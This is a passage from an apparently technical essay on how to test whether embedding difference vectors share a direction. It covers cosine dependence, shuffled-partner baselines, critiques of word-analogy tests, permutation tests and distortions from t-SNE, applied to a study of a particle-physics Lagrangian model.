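An involution such as conjugation puts each item in exactly one pair, so its difference vectors never share an endpoint. Shared endpoints occur with relations such as "tool used by", where "farmer" may appear in several pairs, and with baselines drawn from a small pool. If a researcher forms every possible pair of n items, 4/(n + 1) of the comparisons between pairs involve a common item, which is 19% for 20 words. In the Lagrangian study, Koay and colleagues drew each field's random partner from all possible fields.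 With 2,997 fields, only about 0.1% of comparisons would involve a common field, too few to affect the shape of the baseline.

### A million cosines from 1,497 vectors

N difference vectors give N(N − 1)/2 pairwise cosines, so the 1,497 conjugation vectors give about 1.12 million. These cosines are not independent pieces of evidence, even though a histogram of them looks very smooth. Each vector is used in 1,496 cosines, so one unusual vector affects all 1,496. The cosines also constrain one another. If u and v have a cosine of 0.99, and so do v and w, each angle is about 8 degrees. The angle between u and w is then at most about 16 degrees, so their cosine is at least 0.96.

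Dependence among the cosines is a limited problem when the vectors point in uniformly random directions. Cai and colleagues show that any two of the cosines are then independent, though the whole set is not. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) adds that for a fixed number of vectors even this dependence disappears as the dimension grows. But real difference vectors are concentrated along certain directions. A vector close to a dominant axis has high absolute cosines with many others, and one far from it has low cosines with most of them, so cosines that share a vector tend to be high or low together.

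Because each difference vector appears in many cosines, the average cosine can be less precise than an average of the same number of independent values. At best, when the cosines are pairwise independent, the average of all N(N − 1)/2 values is as precise as if they were fully independent. At worst, it is only as precise as an average of N/2 independent values, the number of comparisons that N vectors allow if no vector is used twice. For 100 pairs, the effective number of observations is therefore between 50 and 4,950, and a researcher who treats all 4,950 cosines as independent could report error bars ten times too narrow. A safer method is to resample whole difference vectors rather than individual cosines, leaving out comparisons between copies of the same vector.

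Even N may overstate the number of separate cases for the Lagrangian model. Its 999 fermion pairs consist of nine combinations of colour and weak label, each repeated with 111 hypercharges. If the network gives similar vectors to fields that differ only in hypercharge, many of those pairs are near-copies, and the peak for fermions is based on far fewer than 999 separate cases.

### Why random fields and random tokens behave differently

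In July, Koay and colleagues found a plateau for random fields but a peak at 0 for random token strings. Effective dimension is the most likely reason for the difference. Subtraction removes the common shift, so that shift cannot explain the difference, and shared endpoints are too rare to explain it.

Fields can differ in only a few ways. Particle type, colour and weak label take just three values each, and any three points lie in a plane. If each label adds its own contribution to the embedding, these three labels need at most six directions, plus however many the network uses for hypercharge. The researchers' appendix supports this. When they reversed only the helicity of each field, the difference vectors had cosines close to 1 with one another, and the same was true when they reversed only the colour label. Both directions also aligned closely with the overall conjugation vectors, which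 suggests that they overlap and reduces the effective dimension further. Hypercharge was the exception, with a broad distribution of cosines.

Random token strings have no such limits. A string of up to 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 39 can take more than 10³¹ forms, and two strings usually differ at nearly every position. If the network turns those differences into many unrelated directions, the cosines between them will cluster around 0, as observed. This peak also indicates that the layer does not map every input to a few directions, so the concentration seems to come from the fields.

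The plateau gives a rough estimate of how few directions matter. If it were flat from 0 to 1, the mean squared cosine would be 1/3, giving an effective dimension of 3. About a fifth of the comparisons between unrelated pairs of fields would then exceed 0.8, where the full set of conjugation vectors has one of its two peaks.

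## Which pairs should the true pairs be compared with?

Random pairs are usually too easy a comparison. Every true pair joins the two classes that the operation connects, such as masculine and feminine words, but most random pairs don't. If the classes are far apart, the true pairs can look much more aligned than random ones even if the network hasn't matched any item with its partner.

A fairer comparison keeps both classes but pairs each item with another item's partner. This is the shuffled-partner baseline, which came out of several years of argument over the king-and-queen test.

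### Why two clusters are enough

Suppose the items form one cluster and their partners another. Let D be the distance between the two centres, and σ the typical (root-mean-square) distance of a point from the centre of its own cluster. A vector from a random item to a random partner is the gap between the centres plus the deviations of the two endpoints. All such vectors share the gap, while the deviations are unrelated from one vector to the next. The dot product of two of these vectors therefore averages D², and the squared length of each averages D² + 2σ², so a typical cosine is

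cos ≈ D² / (D² + 2σ²)

This is 0.33 when the gap equals the spread, 0.67 when it is twice the spread and 0.89 when it is four times the spread. The calculation so far doesn't use any information about which item is paired with which.

Partners matter if an item's position within its cluster is similar to its partner's position within the other cluster. Their deviations then partly cancel, and 2σ² shrinks to 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between an item's deviation and its partner's. When the gap is twice the spread, a correlation of 0.5 raises the typical cosine from 0.67 to 0.80, and only that increase is evidence that partners matter.

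A random-pair baseline can't isolate the rise. When pairs are drawn at random from two pooled classes of equal size, half of them contain two items from the same class, and only a quarter of the comparisons involve two vectors that each connect the two classes.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still uses such a baseline. It compares pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as male and female, with random word pairs in the language model Qwen3-4B. The differences within random pairs average near zero along the direction for the concept, while those within matched pairs are clearly to one side of zero. This is good evidence that the model has a direction separating male words from female ones. But few random pairs contain a male word and a female one, so the comparison doesn't show whether the direction leads from each word to its own counterpart.

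Schluter (2018), *The word analogy testing caveat*, gives a reason to expect words to cluster by category without each word lining up with its partner. Training on text groups words that occur in similar contexts, so "Frenchman", "Spaniard" and "Dane" end up together, and so do "French", "Spanish" and "Danish". Training doesn't require "Dane" to have the same position relative to "Danish" as "Frenchman" has to "French". Schluter points out that shuffling the vectors of the nationalities among themselves would break the analogies but leave the average similarity within the group unchanged.

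### What the king-and-queen test rewards

The standard analogy test accepts only one word as correct. For "Man is to woman as king is to what?", the answer must be "queen", so even "princess" doesn't count. But a network can still pass the test for a reason unrelated to direction.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that when all vectors have length 1, searching for the word nearest to king − man + woman is the same as searching for the word x that maximises

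cos(x, king) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman)

A word can be chosen as the answer just because it is very close to one of the inputs. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", one word embedding gave "Mosul", another Iraqi city, because Mosul is so similar to Baghdad.

Levy and Goldberg also tried using direction alone, choosing the word x that makes x − king most nearly parallel to woman − man. Accuracy fell from 54% to 9% on a standard set of grammatical questions, and from 63% to 15% on a larger mixed set. They explain that this search tends to find feminine words that aren't necessarily royal, so the answer is often in the right class but is the wrong partner for king. Still, 9% is far better than guessing from a vocabulary of about 190,000 words, so the directions carry some information about the answer.

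How much of the standard test's success comes from closeness? Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured it by taking parts of the arithmetic away. In the king-and-queen example, the methods look for the word nearest to these points:

| Method | Point | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | king − man + woman | 60% |
| Ignore "man" | king + woman | 31% |
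| Use only "king" | king | 24% |

The averages cover 14 categories of question and use word2vec embeddings trained with a window of five words on either side. As usual, none of the methods could return an input word. Together, the averages suggest that more than a third of the accuracy on the standard test can be achieved without using a difference vector.

The share varies widely between categories. For plurals, the method that uses only the third word was right 70% of the time, because the nearest neighbour of a singular noun is usually its plural. Linzen also reversed the arrow, looking near king + man − woman, and still got 45% of the plurals right, though the reversed arrow can't have led to those answers. When Linzen allowed the input words as answers, the standard method returned "king", or the corresponding word in other analogies, 93% of the time.

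Linzen also reversed the questions, so that "man is to woman as king is to what?" became "woman is to man as queen is to what?" This changes only the sign of the difference vector, so a test of direction should give similar results both ways, but accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. Some of the largest drops are unsurprising. Accuracy on US cities fell from 69% to 17%, but many cities share a state, so going from state to city is not an operation. However, accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% on well-known capitals and their countries, which are one-to-one. Reversal is a natural check for an involution such as conjugation, which is the same operation in both directions.

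The baselines also changed which embeddings looked best. Of the three versions of word2vec that Linzen tested, the one trained with a two-word window had the lowest standard accuracy, 53%, but it beat the baseline that uses only the third word by 42 points. The version trained with a five-word window had the highest accuracy but beat that baseline by 36 points.

### Shuffling the partners

By 2018, the criticism had left open whether word embeddings failed to represent relations as directions or the test was poor at detecting those directions. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) tried to find out which was true in *Analogies minus analogy test*.

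They began by splitting the analogy score into parts. Write a and a\* for "man" and "woman", b and b\* for "king" and "queen", and o for the difference vectors, so that oₐ = a\* − a and o_b = b\* − b. Leaving aside the division by lengths, the score of the right answer is

(b + oₐ) · b\* = b · b\* + oₐ · o_b + oₐ · b

The product b · b\* measures how similar "king" and "queen" are to each other, and oₐ · o_b measures how well the two difference vectors agree. The remaining product, oₐ · b, does not depend on the answer. With the coordinates of the first toy network, where "king" is at (6, 2) and "queen" is at (5, 5), the score is 40 + 7 − 2 = 45. The similarity of "king" and "queen" contributes 40 of the 45, even though the difference vectors are only 8 degrees apart.

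Fournier and colleagues measured these quantities in a widely used set of word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They took their word pairs from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 pairs each. The relations fall into four types: inflectional (singular and plural nouns), derivational (words formed from other words), encyclopedic (countries and capitals, animals and their sounds) and lexicographic (synonyms and antonyms). Similarity within the pair was the largest part of the score. Agreement between difference vectors was positive for every relation but almost always smaller than the similarity within the pair.

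They also found that the search so often returns "king" because the difference vectors are not parallel enough to lead it to "queen". They ruled out a common explanation from earlier critics, that the difference vectors were too short to move the search away from its starting point, because these vectors are about as long as the word vectors themselves.

To measure the directions themselves, Fournier and colleagues proposed two scores. The offset concentration score is the average cosine between all the difference vectors of a relation:

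OCS = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σ cos(oᵢ, oⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

For 50 pairs, this score is the average of 1,225 distinct cosines. It measures only how parallel the vectors are, so two well-separated clusters can produce a high score.

The pairing consistency score compares the true pairs with shuffled ones. It takes four steps:

1. Calculate the cosines between all the true difference vectors of a relation.
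2. Keep the first words in place and shuffle the second words among them, so that no word keeps its own partner. Calculate the cosines again.
3. Compare the two sets of cosines using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a cosine drawn from the true set is higher than one drawn from the shuffled set.
4. Repeat for 50 shuffles and average the results.

A score of 1 means every true cosine exceeds every shuffled one, and 0.5 means shuffling makes no difference. A score below 0.5 means the true pairs are less parallel than the shuffled ones.

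The researchers then built artificial relations with no true pairing. Some had shuffled partners. Others combined the first words of one relation with the second words of another, for example singular nouns with past-tense verbs. In others, random words replaced the first words, the second words or both. They made ten versions of each kind for every relation. The first six rows of the table give offset concentration, and the last gives pairing consistency.

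| | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Shuffled partners | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Mismatched classes, same type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Mismatched classes, different types | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
| Random first words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Random second words | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.059 |
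| Pairing consistency, true pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

For every type of relation except inflectional, some set of meaningless pairs was more concentrated than the true pairs. In the encyclopedic relations, replacing all the first words with random words gave a concentration of 0.204, slightly more than the 0.198 of the true pairs, because the second words still formed a coherent cluster. When both words were random, the concentration was 0.000, so a researcher who used only that baseline would conclude that all four types of relation have a shared direction.

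Shuffling the pairs shows how much of the concentration depends on matching each word with its correct partner. In the encyclopedic relations, such as country to capital, 86% of the concentration remains after shuffling, so most of it comes from a general direction between two groups of words. In the inflectional relations, only 38% remains.

The pairing consistency score reflects this difference. It was between 0.499 and 0.501 for all the artificial relations and above 0.5 for all four types of true relation. But the inflectional score of 0.851 is much stronger evidence than the encyclopedic score of 0.559, which means that a true cosine is higher than a shuffled one only 56% of the time. The weak lexicographic result fits Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that the cosine fails on similar and contrasting words.

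The new score also changed the ranking of embeddings. Numberbatch, which combines text with a database of general knowledge, answered 36% of inflectional analogies correctly, compared with 69% for word2vec. But on the same relations, Numberbatch had a higher pairing consistency (0.924) than word2vec (0.851).

According to an appendix, another shortcut to avoid is averaging the difference vectors and measuring each one's cosine with the average. Each vector is part of that average, which raises the cosine. Fifty vectors at right angles to one another have a mean cosine of 0.14 with their average, and the same calculation turns a mean pairwise cosine of 0.295 into 0.56.

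Fournier and colleagues therefore agreed with the critics about the analogy test, which they recommended abandoning, but they concluded that embeddings do represent linguistic relations as directions. However, the parallelism is weak, and the vectors are closer to perpendicular than parallel, as Fournier and Dunbar (2021) noted in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*. Even the inflectional average of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so "king minus man plus woman equals queen" greatly overstates how exact the pairing is.

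Fournier and Dunbar also tested Allen and a colleague's 2019 explanation for the parallelograms, which requires "king" and "woman" together to occur among nearly the same words as "man" and "queen" together. When they ranked 100 million word combinations by how well they matched, the supposedly equivalent one came, on average, between about 700,000th and 52 millionth, depending on the relation. As with cosines, the result depended on the comparison, since the mismatch had looked small beside the other errors in the calculation.

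### Left-handed and right-handed fermions

In the Lagrangian model, the gap between left-handed and right-handed fermions might produce the fermions' peak near 1 no matter which fermions are paired. Koay and colleagues did not test this, so the objection is an inference from their set-up and published distributions.

Their random-field baseline hardly addresses it. The 2,997 fields divide equally into scalars, left-handed fermions and right-handed fermions, so a random pair joins a left-handed fermion to a right-handed one with probability 2/9. Both pairs in a comparison do so with probability 4/81, or about 5%. Even if every vector from a left-handed to a right-handed fermion were parallel to every other, this would affect only about 5% of the baseline comparisons.

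The other comparisons in the study bear on the objection to different degrees:

| Comparison | Does it test the gap between left and right? |
|---|---|
| Random fields | Barely, in about 5% of comparisons |
| Random token strings | No, they are not fermions |
| Fields that differ only in helicity | No, each field still has its own counterpart |
| Scalar pairs | Partly, because they have no such gap |
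| Random fields that differ in few tokens | No, they address the effect of small edits |

The scalars are the most informative. Their axis is weaker, as one would expect either if the gap between left and right produced much of the fermion result or if the network had learned a separate rule for fermions.

The problem also partly affects scalars. Of their 498 pairs, 333 join a colour triplet to an antitriplet, so a gap between those two groups could align those pairs' vectors.

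The vectors between fields that differ only in helicity align closely with the conjugation vectors, but this doesn't prove the objection. The two fields in each of these pairs have the same colour, weak label and hypercharge, so whatever those labels contribute to the embeddings can cancel. Mismatched fermions would differ in some of those labels, so their vectors would be less parallel.

The wider the gap, the more of the fermion peak it could account for. By the formula for two clusters, mismatched pairs reach a typical cosine of 0.9 only if the gap is about 4.2 times the spread of each group. The map of the embeddings can't show whether the gap is that wide, because t-SNE does not preserve distances. Shuffling the partners would show whether the gap accounts for nearly all of the peak or only part of it.

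### A permutation test within matched classes

A permutation test turns the shuffled-partner baseline into a probability. It asks how often a random assignment of partners would look at least as parallel as the true one. For conjugation it could run as follows:

1. Choose a measure in advance, such as the mean cosine between all difference vectors. Fix the sign where the classes allow it, for example by always subtracting the right-handed fermion from the left-handed one.
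2. Sort the pairs into matched classes. Within a class, all the items should share every property except the one whose pairing is in question, and so should all the partners.
3. Calculate the measure for the true pairs.
4. Shuffle the partners within each class, recalculate every difference vector and calculate the measure again. With few pairs, go through every possible assignment. With many, draw several thousand at random.
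5. The p-value is the share of assignments, counting the true one, that score at least as high as the true one.

If the network doesn't distinguish true partners from other items in the same class, the true assignment is one of many equally likely ones and will rank first only by chance. These shuffles, unlike those in the pairing consistency score, must be allowed to leave some items with their own partners, because a random assignment sometimes does. The test also accounts for the dependence between cosines that share a vector, because each shuffle recalculates all the cosines and has the same dependence.

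Take four items at (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3), and four partners in a second column at (6, 0), (6, 1), (6, 2) and (6, 3). Three networks place the eight points in exactly these positions and differ only in which partner belongs to which item:

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner of (0, 0) | (6, 0) | (6, 1) | (6, 3) |
| Partner of (0, 1) | (6, 1) | (6, 3) | (6, 2) |
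| Partner of (0, 2) | (6, 2) | (6, 0) | (6, 1) |
| Partner of (0, 3) | (6, 3) | (6, 2) | (6, 0) |
| Mean cosine | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Assignments at least as parallel | 1 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| p-value | 0.04 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Four partners can be assigned in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and the mean cosine over all of them is 0.92. Network B's 0.91 is ordinary among these assignments. It would look like strong evidence of a shared direction if compared with random pairs, because many of those would join two points in the same column and give a vertical vector. Network A's true partners give the most parallel vectors of any assignment, so its p-value is 1/24, the smallest that four pairs allow.

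The test can miss a perfectly regular rule, as in network C, where each item's partner is in a different column with the height flipped. This rule is an involution and makes every partner predictable, but the difference vectors are the least parallel of all 24 assignments. A pairing consistency score would also fall below 0.5. A result at the bottom of the distribution is therefore as interesting as one at the top, and a researcher who would accept either should double the smaller tail probability. A more direct check is to fit a rule to some of the pairs and test whether it predicts the partners of the rest.

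This matters for conjugation because conjugation reverses the sign of the hypercharge. If the Lagrangian model places hypercharges in order along a line, a field and its conjugate are at mirrored positions on that line, as in network C, and shuffling would make the vectors more parallel. If the model represents the digits separately from the minus sign, the digits cancel in the true pairs but not in the shuffled ones, and shuffling would make the vectors less parallel.

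For the fermions, a first test could shuffle the partners among all 999 pairs, still matching each left-handed field with a right-handed one. If the peak near 1 survived unchanged, the gap between left- and right-handed fields would be enough to explain it. A stricter test would shuffle only among pairs whose left-handed members have the same colour and weak label. These pairs differ only in hypercharge, so this would test whether the direction depends on matching fields with the correct hypercharge.

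Both tests are easy to run. The model is public, it would have to process each of the 1,998 fermions only once, and the rest is arithmetic on stored vectors. But with 999 pairs, even a trivial difference could produce a tiny p-value, so a measure of the difference's size, such as the AUC, should appear beside it.

When there are few pairs, matching can make a small p-value impossible. If the four pairs in the toy example belonged to two classes of two, only 2 × 2 = 4 assignments would remain, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.25. A class with a single pair contributes nothing to the test, because it has no other partner to swap in.

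## What does reducing the vectors to three dimensions do to the result?

In the January version of the Lagrangian study, Koay and colleagues ran t-SNE on the embeddings before subtracting them. The peak near 1 therefore came from vectors with three coordinates instead of 1,024, and it may be due as much to t-SNE as to the network.

### The reason for reducing first

Random vectors in 1,024 dimensions are very likely to be almost perpendicular, so a cosine clearly above 0 is evidence of a shared direction. This is a reason to keep all 1,024 dimensions, but Koay and colleagues give it in a footnote as a reason that using the original embeddings "would not be as enlightening". Suppose the conjugation vectors had a typical cosine of 0.3, about the average that Fournier and colleagues found for inflectional word pairs. In 1,024 dimensions, that is almost ten standard deviations from zero. In three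 dimensions, 70% of random comparisons have an absolute cosine above 0.3.

The premise also fails for these particular embeddings, as the July version's broad plateau for random fields shows.

If the embeddings really had been nearly perpendicular to one another, t-SNE would have been a poor choice. It uses only the distances between points, and perpendicular vectors of equal length are all the same distance apart. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) prove that when all points are equally far apart, the best map by t-SNE's own criterion puts them all in the same place. They prove nearly the same for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which are almost equally far apart. In practice, the program may stop at a map that is not the best one, so a researcher may still see structure, but that structure can depend on tiny differences between distances.

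A better argument for reducing the vectors is that it could remove noise. If each embedding contains a large component specific to that item, these components lower the cosines between difference vectors that otherwise share a direction, and removing them would make that direction easier to see. t-SNE ignores this kind of noise, but in a way that makes its map useless for measuring alignment.

### How t-SNE draws a map

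van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced the method for drawing data in two or three dimensions. It has four steps:

1. **Neighbour probabilities.** For each point i, the program gives every other point j a probability of being its neighbour, which falls with distance along a bell curve of width σᵢ: p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ²).
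2. **Perplexity.** The user sets a perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have and typically between 5 and 50. The program adjusts each σᵢ to match it, then combines the two probabilities for each pair into one: pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points.
3. **Starting positions.** The program scatters the points at random near the centre of an empty map. It measures the similarity of two map points as qᵢⱼ, which is proportional to 1 / (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²).
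4. **Gradient descent.** The program moves the points in many small steps to reduce the mismatch Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ). Each step pulls a pair together if its q is too small and pushes it apart if its q is too large. van der Maaten and Hinton used 1,000 steps.

t-SNE measures similarity in the map with a heavy-tailed curve, which falls much more slowly with distance than a bell curve does. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this curve because a map with few dimensions has too little room to preserve all the original distances. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far apart, but in three dimensions only four can. The heavy tails let moderately distant points move much further apart, so t-SNE stretches some distances by design.

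The mismatch in step 4 increases a lot if t-SNE separates two neighbours, but only a little if it places two distant points close together. In step 1, a point five widths away gets a weight of e^(−12.5), or about 4 in a million, and a point ten widths away gets about 2 in 10²². Both weights are practically zero, so t-SNE hardly distinguishes between the two points.

### The same map from parallel and perpendicular vectors

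In step 1, adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same and t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this to explain many of the method's failures.

The cosines between difference vectors do change. For two pairs a, a\* and b, b\*, the dot product depends on four squared distances:

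(a − a\*) · (b − b\*) = ½ (|a − b\*|² + |a\* − b|² − |a − b|² − |a\* − b\*|²)

Adding C to every squared distance leaves the dot product unchanged, because two of the four squared distances in its formula have a plus sign and two have a minus sign. But it also adds C to the squared length of each difference vector, so the cosine moves toward 0. For example, if two pairs of points lie on opposite sides of a square with sides of length 1, their difference vectors are parallel, with a cosine of 1. With C = 99, each squared length rises to 100 while the dot product stays at 1, so the cosine falls to 0.01. A researcher could not tell from the map whether the original difference vectors were parallel or almost perpendicular.

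Giving each item its own extra coordinate, equal to √(C/2) for that item and 0 for all others, produces points with these larger distances. These coordinates are the item-specific noise described above, which Bergam and colleagues accept may be useful to ignore. The conjugation test, however, must account for the size of that noise. If conjugation accounts for 1% of the squared length of each difference vector and the other 99% is specific to the fields involved, the network has at most a faint common direction.

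### Turned clusters and widened gaps

t-SNE can also change the angles between difference vectors by turning parts of the map. Turning or mirroring the whole map does no harm, because it leaves all the cosines as they were. Turning one cluster and not another changes the cosines between them. Suppose one pair lies far from another:

| | First pair | Second pair | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0) and (0, 2) | (100, 0) and (100, 2) | 1 |
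| Second pair turned by 90 degrees | (0, 0) and (0, 2) | (101, 1) and (99, 1) | 0 |

Both pairs keep their length of 2, and no distance between them changes by more than about 1%, so the two arrangements fit t-SNE's objective almost equally well. The map can therefore show parallel vectors as unaligned or perpendicular vectors as aligned. Van der Maaten and Hinton note that large clusters far apart in the map interact like individual points, which have no orientation. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) instead proposes mapping each cluster separately, then rotating and shifting the resulting maps into a meaningful arrangement.

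In the Lagrangian study, scalars and fermions form separate clusters in the t-SNE map. The cosines between a scalar pair and a fermion pair could therefore depend largely on how t-SNE happened to arrange the two clusters.

The map can also create alignment by widening the gap between items and partners. By the formula for two clusters, if the gap grows from half the spread of each cluster to four times the spread, the typical cosine rises from about 0.11 to 0.89. This could have happened to the left-handed and right-handed fermions. Their separation in the map is probably real, since t-SNE was not given the labels and is good at keeping neighbours together, but the width of the gap is much less informative.

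Koay and colleagues also normalised the map points before subtracting them. If this means scaling each point's vector to length 1, every field ends up on a sphere around the map's origin. A conjugate pair is always two scalars or two fermions, while 44% of random pairs contain one of each. If the scalars and fermions covered opposite halves of the sphere, the differences between points in the same half would have an effective dimension of about 2.5 instead of 3, and the mean squared cosine expected by chance would rise from 0.33 to about 0.41. This effect is too small to produce a sharp peak, but it would favour the conjugate pairs over the random ones.

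### How large the distortions are

t-SNE is good at preserving neighbourhoods. van der Maaten and Hinton tested a variant of it on 6,000 images of handwritten digits by giving each image the label of its nearest neighbour. This produced 5.13% errors on the two-dimensional map, slightly fewer than the 5.75% on the original 784 pixel values. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the data, although Li and Mossel point out that such proofs assume settings different from the usual ones.

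Well-separated clusters in a t-SNE map don't show that the clusters are well separated in the data. Bergam and colleagues prove that data with barely separated clusters can produce the same map. They constructed such a dataset to reproduce the map of a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and the two maps were almost indistinguishable. They also took 200 points, all equally far apart, and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE drew strikingly different maps.

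Bergam and colleagues' experiment on 2,225 BBC news articles, which cover five topics, is closer to the Lagrangian study because its embeddings also have 1,024 coordinates. Adding 220 points designed to disrupt the map halved the silhouette score, a measure of how well separated the clusters are. Adding 1,100 outliers had no such effect, because t-SNE placed them in the existing clusters. Bergam and colleagues prove that with many points, no finished t-SNE map can separate one point from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest, however remote the point is in the data. In their experiments, the separation rarely exceeded 0.2 times the diameter.

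UMAP, a relative of t-SNE that pulls neighbours together more strongly, has similar problems. Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP was also highly unstable when points were almost equally far apart, though a single disruptive point affected it less than it affected t-SNE. *scBubbletree* compares distances in t-SNE and UMAP maps of over 1.3 million mouse brain cells with distances in a 20-dimensional version of the data. Pairs of cells the same distance apart in either map could be very different distances apart in the 20-dimensional data.

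Biologists who study single cells disagree about whether such maps are useful. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, say that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes significant distortion, and that the maps are counterproductive even for exploring data. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that these critics used inadequate measures of quality, and that the maps preserve neighbours and classes well enough to be informative. But they agree that the maps do not preserve distances. The conjugation test needs angles between difference vectors, which depend on distances, so both positions give reasons not to use t-SNE for it.

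*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 researchers including Kobak, reaches a similar position. It compared six methods on four datasets. t-SNE best preserved the ten nearest neighbours, while principal component analysis and multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all distances, best preserved the overall pattern of distances. The reviewers defend maps as a source of hypotheses, but advise against running further calculations on two-dimensional maps and against basing definitive scientific statements on maps of two or three dimensions. Taking cosines in a t-SNE map and concluding that a network has learned conjugation goes against both recommendations.

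### Principal components and random projections

If a researcher must reduce the vectors, a linear method such as principal component analysis (PCA) is safer. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most and keeps each point's coordinates along the first few. Because PCA is linear, the difference between two reduced points is the reduced version of their original difference, so parallel difference vectors stay parallel unless they lie entirely in the discarded directions and become zero.

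But vectors that are far from parallel can also become parallel. Suppose two difference vectors are identical in the three coordinates that PCA keeps and perpendicular in the other 1,021. If the first three coordinates contribute 1 to each vector's squared length and the rest contribute 9, the cosine is 1/10 before the reduction and 1 after it.

This is why the share of variance kept matters. In the review by de Bodt and colleagues, the first two principal components kept 6.6% of the variance of 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs and 5.8% of the variance of 3,450 human genomes. They kept about 49% in two single-cell datasets, but those had already been reduced to 50 components. PCA can also discard the operation if the vectors vary little along its direction.

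A random projection keeps k randomly chosen directions instead of the most variable ones. It needs no fitting, so it can't favour a gap between classes just because that gap is large. It also preserves angles approximately. For a true cosine c and a reasonably large k, the standard error of the projected cosine is about

(1 − c²) / √k

With 100 dimensions, the error is about 0.1 for perpendicular vectors and 0.04 for vectors with a cosine of 0.8. With three dimensions, the error for perpendicular vectors rises to 0.58, which is the spread of random directions.

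The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem from 1984, limits the worst error among many vectors. In one standard form, a random projection can keep all squared distances between N points within a factor of 1 ± ε if

k ≥ 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

The lemma can be applied to cosines by scaling the 1,497 conjugation vectors to length 1 and adding their negatives and the origin, which gives 2,995 points. Preserving the squared distances between these points keeps every dot product between the scaled vectors within ε of its true value. For ε = 0.1, the formula requires about 6,900 dimensions, far more than the 1,024 available. Even ε = 0.3 requires about 890. The typical error is much smaller than this bound, but the lemma does not justify reducing the vectors to three dimensions.

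| | No reduction | PCA to 3 | Random projection to 3 | t-SNE to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do parallel vectors stay parallel? | Yes | Yes, unless they vanish | Yes, unless they vanish | Not necessarily |
| Do perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular? | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Does the result depend on a random start? | No | No | Yes | Usually |
| Chance of an absolute cosine above 0.8, if vectors spread evenly | Almost zero | 20% | 20% | 20% |

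Reducing the Lagrangian model's vectors is unnecessary in practice, because a laptop can compute all 1.12 million cosines between the full vectors in a few seconds.

### What a study should report

A researcher who reduces the vectors first should give enough detail for others to repeat the calculation. For PCA, this includes the number of components, the share of variance they keep, and whether they were fitted to the embeddings or to the difference vectors. Fitting them to the difference vectors favours alignment, because it selects the directions in which those vectors are longest. For t-SNE, the details include the perplexity, number of steps, starting positions, random seed and software version. Koay and colleagues give none of these in their January section on embeddings.

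t-SNE can produce a different map with each random seed. van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality of their maps varied little between runs, but two maps of equal quality can have their clusters rotated differently. A study should therefore repeat the whole test with several seeds and report how much the distribution of cosines changes.

The researcher also has to recompute the baseline after the reduction, using the same map. In January, Koay and colleagues did this for random pairs, but they would have needed a shuffled-partner baseline in the same map to tell whether a widened gap was enough to produce the peak.

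### What the revised result shows

In July, Koay and colleagues describe no reduction before taking the cosines, and the footnote about perpendicular vectors is gone. They still use t-SNE to draw the map of fields. They don't state that they changed the method, but the result for random token strings is strong evidence that they did. In three dimensions, the mean squared cosine between pairs of vectors in a large set can't fall noticeably below 1/3, however the vectors are arranged. A distribution concentrated near 0, like the one for random token strings, therefore needs more than three dimensions.

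The fermion peak near 1 also appears in this version, so it does not depend on t-SNE, but the gap between left-handed and right-handed fields could still explain it. The single peak for all fields does not appear.

t-SNE is the most likely explanation for the January peak, but the two versions may differ in other ways, such as which position in the sequence the vectors came from and whether the researchers normalised them. To isolate the effect of t-SNE, a researcher could run it on the July vectors with 20 different seeds and repeat the January calculation on each map. A peak near 1 in every map would show that the reduction is enough to produce it. If the peak appeared with only some seeds, the January result would have depended on the points' random starting positions.

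## Could small token edits explain the alignment?

In the Lagrangian model's notation, an antitriplet is a triplet with a minus sign in front of the 3. Reversing a field's colour therefore always adds or removes the same token in the same slot. If the same token change shifts the embedding in roughly the same way each time, the difference vectors will align even in a network that has learned nothing about conjugation. This could account for part of the fermion peak near 1, which does not depend on t-SNE.

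### Alignment without learning

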